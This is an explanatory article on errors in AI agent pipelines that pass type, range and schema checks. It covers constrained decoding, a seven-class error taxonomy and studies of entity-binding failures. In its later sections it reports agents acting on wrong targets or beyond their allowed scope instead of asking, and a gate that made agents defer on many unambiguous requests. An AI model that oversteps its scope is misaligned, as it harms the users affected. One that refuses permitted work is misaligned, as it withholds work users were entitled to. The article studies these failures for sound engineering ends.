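# Errors in AI agent pipelines that pass type, range and schema checks

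## What type, range and schema checks establish

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are functions in ordinary code that search a database, send an email or refund a payment. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, usually a tool call, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that query databases, write code and cooperate with other agents over many steps. Many agents work inside a pipeline, a sequence of steps by models, tools and ordinary code in which each step's output is passed to the next. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

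A tool call is a structured request containing a tool name and arguments. The model writes it as text, usually in JSON, a notation for named fields and their values. The surrounding program reads the text and runs the function. The developer describes the expected form in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values. Below is an invented refund tool for an online shop, in the layout that Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents, followed by a call to it.

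```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 500},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "amount", "reason"],
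    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "input": {"order_number": "40718823", "amount": 62.50, "reason": "damaged"}
}
```

The program can test this call before running it. A local check tests one step's output using only that output and its schema. The call above passes every local check that the schema supports, but it may still refund the wrong order, or refund a customer who wanted a replacement. A well-formed error is an output that passes every local check applied to it but is still wrong for the task.

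### What each check tests

The refund schema supports six checks. The values in the table are invented too.

| Check | Example it rejects | Example it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | a call with a missing bracket | any complete JSON text |
| Required fields | a call with no amount | an amount that the model guessed |
| Type | "sixty-two" as the amount | 26.50 in place of 62.50 |
| Pattern | a seven-digit order number | another customer's order number |
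| Permitted list | "broken" as the reason | "late" for a parcel that arrived damaged |
| Numeric range | a refund of 6,250 | a refund of 500 on an order of 62.50 |

A stricter schema would stop some of the errors in the last column, but it would also reject some valid values. A maximum of 100, for example, would block the refund of 500 and also a legitimate refund on an order of 450.

A required field can itself cause an error. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its schema feature, tells developers to mark every field as required, and the model then returns a value for each. If the customer gave no reason, a model that calls the refund tool must still pick one of the three reasons. OpenAI shows how to allow a null value instead, and warns that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema.

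### Enforcing a schema while the model writes

Developers can enforce a schema after generation or during it, using constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step the decoder blocks any token that would make a valid output impossible. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for writing such constraints, defines a constraint as a predicate that accepts some strings and rejects the rest. A partial output is completable if some continuation would make the whole string satisfy the predicate, and decoding is sound if every string it produces satisfies it. The constraint can be much richer than a JSON schema, but it can only test the string itself.

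OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a new GPT-4o model scored 100% on the company's own tests of complex schemas, while an older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%. Anthropic followed with a public beta on 14 November 2025 and general availability on 4 February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Google also offers "type-safe results" for its Gemini models, according to its *Structured outputs*.

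For tool calls in strict mode, Anthropic guarantees a tool name from the supplied list and arguments that match the schema. It gives the example of a booking tool with a whole-number field for passengers. Without strict mode, the model might send the word "two" or the string "2". With strict mode, Anthropic writes, "the response always contains `passengers: 2`". However, the grammar ensures only that the value is a whole number, so the model could still send 3 if it misinterpreted a request for two passengers.

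The guarantees also cover different parts of a schema. OpenAI supports patterns, numeric minimums and maximums, and array lengths, though not for fine-tuned models. Anthropic and AWS, whose Bedrock service hosts models from several companies, enforce types, lists of permitted values and simpler patterns, but not numeric ranges or string lengths. With either provider, the limit of 500 in the refund schema would therefore need a later check. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that, for structured replies, most of the company's client libraries remove the limit from the schema, copy it into the field's description, and test the reply against the original schema if the helper function validates replies. One TypeScript helper does not validate them, so it accepts a number over the limit without reporting an error.

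Even the supported parts have exceptions. A refusal, or a reply that hits its length limit, may not match the schema, though both leave a marker that a program can detect. Anthropic's mode may also change the capitalization of a value from a permitted list, and the response then completes without an error. Compilation can also introduce errors, because the decoder follows a grammar built from the schema, and the grammar can differ from the schema. *DConstrain* (2026) audited 305 schemas that had caused problems for its own compiler. For 124 of them, a bounded search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar, another constrained-decoding engine, accepted but the original schema did not. This is not a general failure rate, because the audit selected hard cases.

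When constrained decoding works as intended, it corrects the format of the output and sometimes the content too. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models each broke the schema on either one or three tasks. Constrained decoding eliminated these failures. Two models had written receipt prices as strings, and forcing them to write numbers gave correct prices. Another task called for a web search and then an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call, not two.

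*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared native and schema-constrained output on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models call functions correctly. The Llama and Mistral models already produced parseable calls every time, and adding the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. The samples were small, at 40 items per category for each of five random seeds, but this result would be expected because the constraint only removes invalid strings.

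### Checking the output afterwards

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied schema enforcement after generation, without constrained decoding. Each prompt stated a schema written in Pydantic, a Python library for declaring and checking data formats, and asked for JSON only. A validator checked the replies. If a reply failed, the program sent the error message back to the model, allowing up to three more attempts. The questions came from HotpotQA, which contains general-knowledge questions that each require several facts, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances. Each question went through three steps: identify the entities in it, gather facts about them, and answer with a stated confidence.

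Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models made 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 (28.2%) failed validation. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of those failures; without it, the rate falls to 9.3%. In 681 cases, the model had wrapped its JSON in a markdown code fence, the marks that set off code in formatted text. Another 263 failures mainly involved length limits, 126 involved patterns, and 38 returned the schema instead of an answer. Removing the fences made only 48.0% of the wrapped outputs valid, because most of the others also contained text that was too long.

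Verma found no type errors in the data, no failure caused mainly by an out-of-range number, and one missing field, which was masked by a code fence. Part of the reason is that Pydantic by default converts types where it can, so the string "3" passes as the number 3. The ranges were also wide, such as a relevance score from 0 to 1 or a count of two to eight facts. Still, on this evidence, type and range checks on current commercial models are close to the point where nearly every output passes, so an engineer learns very little about any particular output from a pass.

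A rejection also did not mean that the content was wrong. One GPT-5.6 model had to supply an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. It returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but failed because the identifier had to start with a letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times because its answers were too long. Some, for example, had 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. All 18 passed when Verma tested the same stored outputs against higher limits.

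The study did not judge whether accepted answers were true, so it gives no rate for errors that passed the checks. One schema rule compared two fields, requiring the label "high" for any confidence above 0.8. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 and the label "high" satisfies that rule whether it is true or false. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three steps, meaning that all three outputs had the right form. No check tested whether the identifiers in a later step had appeared in the first one. Verma notes that Pydantic could compare the two outputs if the program also gave the validator the earlier one.

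### Why the output alone cannot settle correctness

The limit has a short proof. Let *x* be an output and *w* the context, meaning the user's intent and the state of the world. Let *C*(*x*, *w*) be 1 if *x* is correct in *w* and 0 otherwise. If the schema is fixed in advance, a local check is a function *L*(*x*) that returns 1 to accept *x* and 0 to reject it.

Suppose the schema permits two outputs, *a* and *b*, but only *a* is correct in context *w*₁ and only *b* is correct in context *w*₂. A check that works in *w*₁ needs *L*(*a*) = 1 and *L*(*b*) = 0, while *w*₂ requires the opposite values, so no single function *L* works in both. Using a longer pattern or adding a rule between fields doesn't solve this, because the check is still a function of the output *x* alone.

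The tightest local check that never rejects a correct output accepts the set

*A* = { *x* : *C*(*x*, *w*) = 1 for some possible *w* }.

If an agent outputs a member of *A* that is wrong in the actual context, the error is well-formed and passes the local check. If the correct output is the same in every context, as with a currency field in a shop that only takes dollars, *A* has one member and the local check is enough.

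The proof only rules out a local check that gets every case right. Local checks can still supply evidence. An unusually large refund may be wrong more often than a small one, and a program can hold it for review. If the model copies context into its output, for instance by quoting the customer's words next to the order number, a local check can also compare the two fields, but whether the quotation is accurate is still a fact about *w*.

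The order number in the refund call shows how much the context contributes. Suppose the shop has 2 million orders on record, and this customer placed four of them and wants a refund for one.

| Check | Numbers it admits | Needed besides the call and its schema |
|---|---|---|
| Eight digits | 100,000,000 | nothing |
| The order exists | 2,000,000 | the order database |
| The order belongs to this customer | 4 | the database and the customer's verified identity |
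| The customer meant this order | 1 | the conversation, and perhaps a further question |

Only the pattern check is local. Each of the others reads *w*, so it needs access to something outside the call. If the agent's mistakes were random digits and the shop's order numbers were spread evenly across the range, the existence check would catch 49 in 50 mistakes. But an agent that has just read the customer's order list can instead copy a number from the wrong line. That number exists and belongs to the customer, so it passes three of the four checks.

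A developer can also put context into the schema. Before each request, the program looks up the customer's four orders and writes them into the permitted list for `order_number`. The test then looks like an ordinary schema check, but the schema is no longer fixed, and the lookup performs the ownership check. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 permitted values in a schema, which is enough for four orders but not for 2 million. Intent is harder to list. Bi and colleagues define one test of intent, which checks whether an action fits the reasoning before it. The test takes the previous step's purpose, the tool name and the arguments as inputs, and a second language model makes the judgment from the relevant parts of the trace.

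### Failures that stop a run and failures that let it continue

When a call is malformed, the parser or validator raises an error, usually one that identifies the field and the broken rule, and the program can retry or halt. In Verma's data, all 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed, but retries produced a valid output in 451 cases. The other 24 used up their attempts and ended their runs, and each had an error in the log.

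Suppose instead that the agent refunds the wrong one of the customer's four orders. The payment service reports success, the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and the next step in the pipeline closes the complaint. Every later step relies on the false premise that the right order was refunded, and the trace contains no error message. Bi and colleagues' list of agent failures also puts runtime errors during a tool call in one category and the use of irrelevant or misleading context in another. Failures in the second category need not raise an exception.

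Enforcing a schema can turn a visible error into a silent one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, found that constraints help when they remove syntax failures without disturbing the model's search for an answer, and hurt when they turn "visible format failures into valid wrong decisions". An engineer who watches only the count of validation errors would see both outcomes as improvements. In the search-and-email task, one of Chavan's constrained models produced both calls with every parameter present, and the automatic scorer gave it full marks. But the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A program that ran the call would have sent that email and logged a success.

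## Sorting an error into its class

Well-formed errors fall into seven classes according to where they enter a run: wrong referent, wrong value, misread or misleading tool result, stale observation, dropped step, loss at a handoff, and misread goal. The class matters because evidence that exposes one kind of error may be useless for another. The customer's address book can show that a parcel is going to the wrong building, but not that a price rose after the agent read it. Some kinds of error can also become more common while others do not. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) modified the tools that agents were using. Planning errors and misinterpreted tool results each rose by about a third, while malformed calls did not rise significantly.

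### One request, seven wrong runs

A customer writes to an online shop: "Exchange the black lamp in my last order for two brass ones, only if it costs under $50, and send them to my office." Earlier in the chat, the customer said that they had less than $50 left to spend, so the limit applies to the extra charge for the whole exchange. The agent can look up orders, prices and saved addresses. Only one of its tools changes anything:

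`exchange_item(order_id, old_item_id, new_item_id, quantity, address_id)`

The schema requires all five fields. Each identifier is a letter followed by digits, and the quantity is a whole number from 1 to 10. The shop's fictional records include the following.

| Record | Identifier |
|---|---|
| The customer's last order, from September | W205 |
| An earlier order, from June | W118 |
| Black lamp (one in each order) | L10 |
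| Brass lamp | L24 |
| The customer's home | A1 |
| The customer's office | A2 |
| The office of the customer's partner | A3 |

The black lamp cost $40. If brass lamps cost $42 each, two of them come to $84 and the exchange adds $44. The agent should then send this call:

```json
{
  "name": "exchange_item",
  "input": {"order_id": "W205", "old_item_id": "L10", "new_item_id": "L24",
            "quantity": 2, "address_id": "A2"}
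}
```

If brass lamps cost $48 each, the exchange adds $56, and the agent should leave the order unchanged and tell the customer why. The schema has no price field, so the call looks the same whether or not the agent applied the limit.

| Class | What went wrong | Brass lamp's price at the time of the call | Difference from the call above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | The agent took the partner's office for "my office" | $42 | `address_id` is A3 |
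| Wrong value | The agent asked for one lamp | $42 | `quantity` is 1 |
| Misread or misleading tool result | The price tool returned 48 for one lamp, and the agent took it as the price of two | $48 | none |
| Stale observation | The agent read a price of $42 and acted the next day, after the price had risen | $48 | none |
| Dropped step | The agent never looked up the price | $48 | none |
| Loss at a handoff | One agent's summary told the next that the customer "would like to keep the cost low" | $48 | none |
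| Misread goal | The agent took $50 as the limit for each lamp | $48 | none |

All seven calls pass the schema. The last five are identical to the correct call, and each leads to a $56 charge that the customer had ruled out. To tell those five apart, an engineer needs the rest of the trace and the shop's price history. The trace shows whether the agent looked up a price, how it interpreted the answer, and what any summary contained. The price history shows when the price rose from $42 to $48.

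In both of the first two classes, the call contains a wrong entry. A referent is the thing that a name or identifier picks out, and binding is choosing a referent for an expression such as "my office". *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) divides an action into a tool, a set of bindings and the remaining arguments. In `exchange_item`, four fields are bindings and only the quantity is a remaining argument. Whether a field is a binding doesn't depend on its type. If the tool took a street address as text, a wrong address would still be a wrong referent, because it would pick out the wrong place.

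The class for tool results covers both an agent misreading an accurate result, as in the table, and a tool returning a result that would mislead even a careful reader, such as a price without tax in a field named `total`. A stale observation differs from both because the agent correctly understood an accurate result, but the result stopped being true before the agent acted.

### The sorting procedure

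The first task is to choose which error to classify. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, uses "error" for a problem at one step and "failure" for the final outcome. The distinction is useful because agents recover from some of their errors. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs in two passes. They first marked every point where the agent went wrong, including mistakes it later corrected. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one in the causal chain that the agent did not recover from.

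Once the engineer has found that error, six questions sort it. The first "no" names the class.

1. Did the agent read the goal correctly? If not, the class is misread goal.
2. Did the plan contain every required step, and did the agent carry each one out? If not, it is a dropped step.
3. Did each instruction survive its handoffs? If not, it is a loss at a handoff.
4. Did the agent read its information correctly, and was that information still true when it acted? If the agent misread a result or the tool misled it, the class is misread or misleading tool result. If the information had gone out of date, it is a stale observation.
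5. Did each identifier pick out the right thing? If not, it is a wrong referent.
6. Was each remaining value right? If not, it is a wrong value.

The questions follow the agent's path from the request to the call. The agent interprets the request, plans, perhaps passes the work on, gathers information and fills in the fields. An early mistake can surface as a wrong identifier at the end, so an engineer who started with the fields would miss its origin. The order of the questions also settles cases where two mistakes occur in the same step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as a thought, an action and the environment's response. An agent can misread a list in the thought and send the wrong identifier in the action of the same step, so the time of the step cannot separate the two mistakes.

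If all six answers are "yes" and the outcome is still wrong, the fault lies outside the seven classes. For example, the exchange function might have a bug and ship the wrong lamp after a correct call. An agent that makes up a price gets a "no" at question 2, because it skipped the lookup and had no result to misread.

The procedure assigns a class even when the agent acted reasonably. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at that point. By that standard, an agent made no error if it had no reason to expect a price rise or if it trusted a misleading field. That is a fair way to judge an agent, but the customer still pays $56. An engineer looking for faults in the pipeline therefore has to count these runs too, and needs records from outside the trace to find them.

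Ambiguous requests need another rule. Without the earlier message about money, "it" could mean one brass lamp, the pair or the extra charge. Babu and Indukuri call an expression ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has used the instruction and the available records. They say the agent should then ask, and they count acting on a guess as unsafe. The same rule works for goals, so an agent that guesses wrong about the meaning of the $50 limit has misread the goal. Although "it" has a referent, the word sets a condition of the request instead of naming a record in the shop's system, so misreading it belongs under question 1, not question 5.

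Classes finer than these seven would be harder to apply consistently. Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort the same mistakes into 10 families and 88 narrower categories. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.66 for the families but 0.30 for the narrower categories. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

### Two boundary cases

In the first case, the agent misreads a tool result and copies the wrong identifier from it. The order tool lists the oldest order first, but the agent takes the top line as the most recent order and sends W118. That order, from June, also contains a black lamp, so the shop's system accepts the exchange. The class is misread tool result because the answer to question 4 is already "no", even though the only wrong entry in the call is an identifier, which suggests a wrong referent. If the agent had read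 both dates correctly and still chosen W118, the class would be wrong referent.

The two mistakes need different fixes. Listing the newest order first would probably prevent the misreading, but it would help less if the agent knew the dates and chose badly. To tell the mistakes apart, the engineer needs some record of how the agent interpreted the list. If the trace contains only the calls and results, the engineer can use "wrong referent" to describe the visible error but should note that its origin is unknown.

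In the second case, a step is missing because a summary omitted it. One agent talks to the customer and plans a price check, but its summary for a second agent leaves the check out, so the second agent makes the exchange without looking up the price. In the second agent's trace, the omission looks exactly like a dropped step.

For question 2, the engineer should judge each agent against the instructions it had. The first agent planned the price check, and the second carried out everything in the summary, so both pass. The answer to question 3 is "no", and the class is loss at a handoff. If the first agent had never planned the check, the class would be dropped step, because the step would have been missing before the handoff. The class would also be dropped step if the summary had included the check and the second agent had skipped it.

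A summary can mention an instruction without making clear that it is mandatory. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a document lacks the approval it needs before it is sent. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. The lamp summary has the same defect, since "would like to keep the cost low" turns a condition into a preference.

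### Why the earliest error gets the label

An early error changes what every later step works with. In the human step labels that Rahman and colleagues used, agents went wrong on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step in software engineering, and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that gap may come from hard stretches of a task, where several steps would go wrong independently, so the figures do not prove that one error causes the next.

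They addressed the cause more directly by sorting 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands and repeated calls, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were fresh, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. Language models made this judgment, and two of them agreed on it only fairly well (κ = 0.64). Still, if developers chose what to fix by counting the most visible mistakes, they would spend much of their time on consequences of earlier errors.

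The end of a run is an especially poor place to look for the cause of a failure. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. An obvious late error can also be misleading. In one run, Barke and colleagues' diagnostic tool identified a safety block at step 51 as the cause, but the agent had earlier treated a failed PDF download as successful, and that caused the failure.

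Several papers test whether an error caused a failure by considering a hypothetical correction. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts an error as decisive if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps carried out correctly. In the first boundary case, both reading the list properly and replacing W118 with W205 in the call pass this test. *TRAJDEBUG* breaks such ties by choosing the earliest decisive error, as does *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for finding the step responsible for a failure.

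Taken literally, though, the test also counts errors that the agent had already overcome, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong afterwards. In a run that Barke and colleagues describe, a web-browsing agent could not access a document at step 3, and the 2025 benchmark labels that error as the cause of the run's failure. But the coordinating agent then gave the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the file. Barke and colleagues instead label step 33, where the file-handling agent tried to open the file at a path that did not exist.

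*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test: whether the later failure could still have happened by the observed path if this step had been correct and the record before it the same. The access failure at step 3 is not the cause, because the later failure could have happened the same way without it. It could not have happened that way without the misread order list, because the agent copied W118 from its misreading. This test suits the sorting procedure better, although it still requires a judgment about events that did not happen. *Failure as a Process* avoids that kind of judgment by using "unrecoverable" to mean only that nobody observed the agent recovering from the error.

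### What a single label leaves out

Suppose the agent sends one lamp to the partner's office. The call contains a wrong referent and a wrong value, and neither caused the other. Question 5 comes before question 6, so the call is labeled wrong referent and the quantity error is not counted. If a developer then fixed only the address handling, the agent would send the order to the right office but still get the quantity wrong.

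When no single correction would fully repair a failure, *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding the responsible step in multi-agent systems, instead labels the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. That requires a measure of harm, and it isn't obvious, for example, whether two lamps at the wrong office are worse than one at the right office.

Runs with several errors are common in long tasks. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents browse the web and handle files, and 68% of those runs contained at least two. Labeling only one failure per run would leave out 251 of the 295. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because many of the failures are repeats. In one run with 22 marked failures, most involve either the same missing piece of information or the same unhelpful plan to send an email.

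Other runs may have no suitable step to label. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task; the failure built up gradually.

Experts also disagree about which steps matter. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three specialists independently mark the steps that led to failure in 289 runs, without telling them what a correct strategy would look like. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement reflects different views of how the agents should have approached the task. Barke and colleagues reported much higher agreement, with an average κ of 0.89 on 30 runs, but their annotators shared a set of categories and guidelines. Shared rules make labels more consistent, which helps with counting,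 but two people who follow the same rule can still agree on the wrong cause.

A fuller record avoids most of these losses. For each run, Barke and colleagues keep an ordered list of failures, give each a category and a reason, and mark the critical one separately. An engineer can do the same with the seven classes and link any error caused by another to its cause. For the lamp run with two errors, the record would list A3 and the quantity of 1 without a link, so the developer would know to fix both.

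## Checking that a call acts on the right entity

An agent can pick the wrong record whenever the user's words fit more than one. People use context to work out which one is meant. For example, a customer might write "my office" and know which building they mean, but the agent sees only a list of saved addresses. Babu and Indukuri distinguish seven situations in which more than one record fits.

| Situation | Request | Competing records | What separates them |
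|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | "Email Alex about the launch" | two contacts named Alex | which one works on the launch |
| Document version | "Share the launch plan" | a draft and a final copy | version and date of last edit |
| Temporal | "Move the launch meeting" | several dates in a recurring series | date and attendees |
| Account collision | "Update the Northwind renewal" | a company and its subsidiary | the contract |
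| Near duplicate | "Close the login bug" | two tickets with similar titles | the full descriptions |
| Cross-system | "Add a note to Falcon" | a ticket and a customer account, both named Falcon | what the conversation was about |
| True ambiguity | "Delete the old launch plan" | several old launch plans | only the user's answer |

In every row except the last, the agent could find the target by looking at the right details. Checks of form, existence and ownership can all pass on the wrong record, as with the refund customer's four orders.

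### Right tool, wrong entity

Babu and Indukuri define the error formally. Let *t*(*a*) be the tool that action *a* uses and *ê*(*a*) the entity it acts on. Let *t*\* be the correct tool and *e*\* the entity that the user meant. An entity binding failure occurs when

*t*(*a*) = *t*\* and *ê*(*a*) ≠ *e*\*.

Rescheduling the wrong meeting meets this definition. Deleting the right meeting instead of rescheduling it does not, because there the tool is wrong.

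When a request mentions several entities, the call is wrong if the agent misidentifies any of them. "Send Alex the latest launch document" requires both the right person and the right file. An agent that identified each correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get both right only about 90% of the time.

The definition requires knowing the intended entity, *e*\*. Test designers can specify it in advance, except for truly ambiguous requests, which have none. A running system never has *e*\*, so it has to determine from the available records whether one candidate is clearly the intended entity.

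### The threshold-and-margin gate

Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between the agent's choice of tool and the call itself. It works in five steps.

1. List the entities that the tool requires. An email tool requires a person, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. For each expression *m* in the request, retrieve a candidate set: every record that could plausibly match. The search should be broad, because later steps can only choose among the records it returns.
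3. Give each candidate *e* a score *s*(*m*, *e*) from 0 to 1 for how well it matches.
4. Take the best candidate *ê* and the runner-up *e*₂. The binding is resolved if *s*(*m*, *ê*) > *τ* and *s*(*m*, *ê*) − *s*(*m*, *e*₂) > *δ*, where *τ* is a minimum score and *δ* a minimum lead.
5. Run the call if every required binding is resolved. Otherwise, ask the user, and mention the detail that separates the candidates, such as each Alex's team.

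The gate also stores the evidence for each choice, so an engineer can later see why the agent chose one Alex over another. The table below applies the gate to "Alex" with *τ* = 0.70 and *δ* = 0.15, using invented scores.

| Candidates found | Best score | Second score | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people on the launch team | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 | ask, because the lead is too small |
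| One on the launch team, one in sales | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.29 | act |
| Two people with weak links to the launch | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 | ask, because the best score is too low |
| Two people, neither of them the intended Alex | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 | act on the wrong person |

The margin test matters because the scores rate each candidate separately. If they were probabilities that a given Alex is the intended one, they would add up to at most 1, so two candidates could not score 0.81 and 0.74. Any best score above 0.70 would leave less than 0.30 for the runner-up, a lead of more than 0.40, and the margin test would never block a call.

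Even when the candidate set is complete, the gate can pass a call that has the right entities in the wrong fields. It tests whether each expression has a resolved entity and whether the call has entities of the required types, so a call that moves money between two accounts would pass with the sender and recipient swapped. A developer who adopts the gate also needs to test each entity's role.

### What happened when agents had to act

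Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran five models on each task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method. Four methods required the agent to act. In direct execution, the agent received the request, the records and the tools, and produced a call. Two others first narrowed the list of tools, and the fourth gave the agent a retrieved set of candidates. The last two methods were versions of the gate and could defer.

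Agents never used a wrong tool, but with the four methods that had to act, they chose the wrong entity in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. The rate was 26.0% both with candidate retrieval and under direct execution. The models could already see the competing records, so a shorter list of the same records did not help them identify the one the user meant.

The rate varies widely between the situations. These counts for direct execution use group sizes inferred from the published percentages.

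| Situation | Tasks | Wrong-entity runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 8 | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| True ambiguity | 5 | 25 of 25 | 100% |
| Name collision and cross-system | 13 | 13 of 65 | 20% |
| Document version, account collision, near duplicate, and unambiguous requests | 34 | 0 of 170 | 0% |

The 26.0% error rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Without the temporal and truly ambiguous tasks, it would be 5.5% (13 of 235 runs). The agent was certain to fail the five truly ambiguous tasks, because it had to act and any action counted as wrong. If only those five were excluded, the error rate would be 19.3% (53 of 275 runs).

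The temporal result also deserves some suspicion. All five models missed the labeled target on all eight tasks, typically by moving an internal "launch sync" instead of the launch event. The models may share a weakness, but the requests may also have been less clear than their author thought. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that other annotators might disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

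### What the gate gave up

These counts, calculated from the published percentages, show that both versions of the gate reduced wrong-entity actions to zero by deferring in most runs.

| Outcome in 300 runs | Direct execution | Gate | Gate with tool filtering and stored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 222 | 95 | 78 |
| Wrong-entity action | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Deferral on a truly ambiguous task | 0 | 25 | 25 |
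| Deferral on a task with one right target | 0 | 180 | 197 |
| Safe success | 74.0% | 40.0% | 34.3% |

Safe success counts correct actions, plus deferrals on truly ambiguous tasks. The simpler gate deferred in 68.3% of runs, but truly ambiguous tasks account for only 8.3 percentage points of that. At least 75 of its other deferrals came in situations where direct execution never made a mistake. The gate prevented 78 wrong actions but also at least 127 correct ones.

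Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a question. Suppose a wrong action does harm *w*, a question does harm *q*, and the user's answer always leads to the right action. The gate then reduces total harm if 78*w* > 205*q*, which means a wrong action must be more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a question. Deleting the wrong document easily meets that condition, but opening the wrong ticket to read it might not. Safe success counts both an unnecessary question and a wrong deletion as failures, so its fall from 74.0% to 40.0% makes the gate look worse than it would be in a system where questions do little harm.

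The over-clarification rate of 0.0% that Babu and Indukuri report also makes the gate look better than it is, because it counts only questions about unambiguous requests. If the gate asked which version of a document the user meant, that question would not count, even though all five models had picked the right version under direct execution.

The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, an agent with no gate that is allowed to ask questions. The gate in the experiment was a set of prompt instructions to compare the candidates and act only with enough support. It computed no numerical scores, so the experiment never varied *τ* or *δ*. The experiment shows that models hold back when instructed to, and that they can do so far too often. A developer who wants a numerical gate would have to choose the two values by counting the wrong actions and unnecessary questions at each setting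 on labeled requests from their own system.

### Agents that were free to ask

Allowing agents to ask questions does not by itself stop them from guessing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several earlier studies of this problem, including one in which agents tended to make up missing arguments and another in which ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation.

The most detailed test involves DevOps, the work of building, releasing and operating software. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. The versions varied in three ways:

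- how clearly the request stated the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identified the target, from a unique name down to phrases such as "the old one" (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels)

Five combinations of a model and a coding program handled all 2,208 requests in isolated containers. The agents could run commands without approval, but could also stop and ask. A script compared the environment before and after each run and checked the changes against a list of objects the agent was allowed to change.

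The agents changed a wrong target in 13.1% to 31.8% of all runs, depending on the combination. The study's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% also includes actions that went too far, and it covers only runs where the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the two kinds of violation together range from 27.0% to 46.3%.

The precision of the target mattered much more than the clarity of the intent.

| Among runs where the agent acted | Clearest wording | Vaguest wording |
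|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, as the target became vaguer | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Wrong target, as the intent became vaguer | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Correct and within scope, as the target became vaguer | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Correct and within scope, as the intent became vaguer | 50.9% | 29.4% |

These rates leave out the runs in which an agent held back, and agents did hold back somewhat more as requests became vaguer. Allowing for that, wrong targets rose from about 7% to 45% of all runs as the target became vaguer, and from about 23% to 29% as the intent did. The difference survives, although part of it follows from the design. A request for "the old one" may fit several objects, but the script accepts only one, so an agent that acts is bound to be wrong often. When the request names the target precisely and is vague about the action, the agent can often work out the rest from the environment. (Errors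 about what the user wanted to achieve belong to the class of misread goals.)

With the vaguest targets, agents acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs when they should have asked a question first. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of all its runs in one coding program and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action, but they did not test this.

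The agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). A developer therefore can't rely on these agents to be more careful with dangerous calls, and would have to set a stricter threshold outside the model for those calls.

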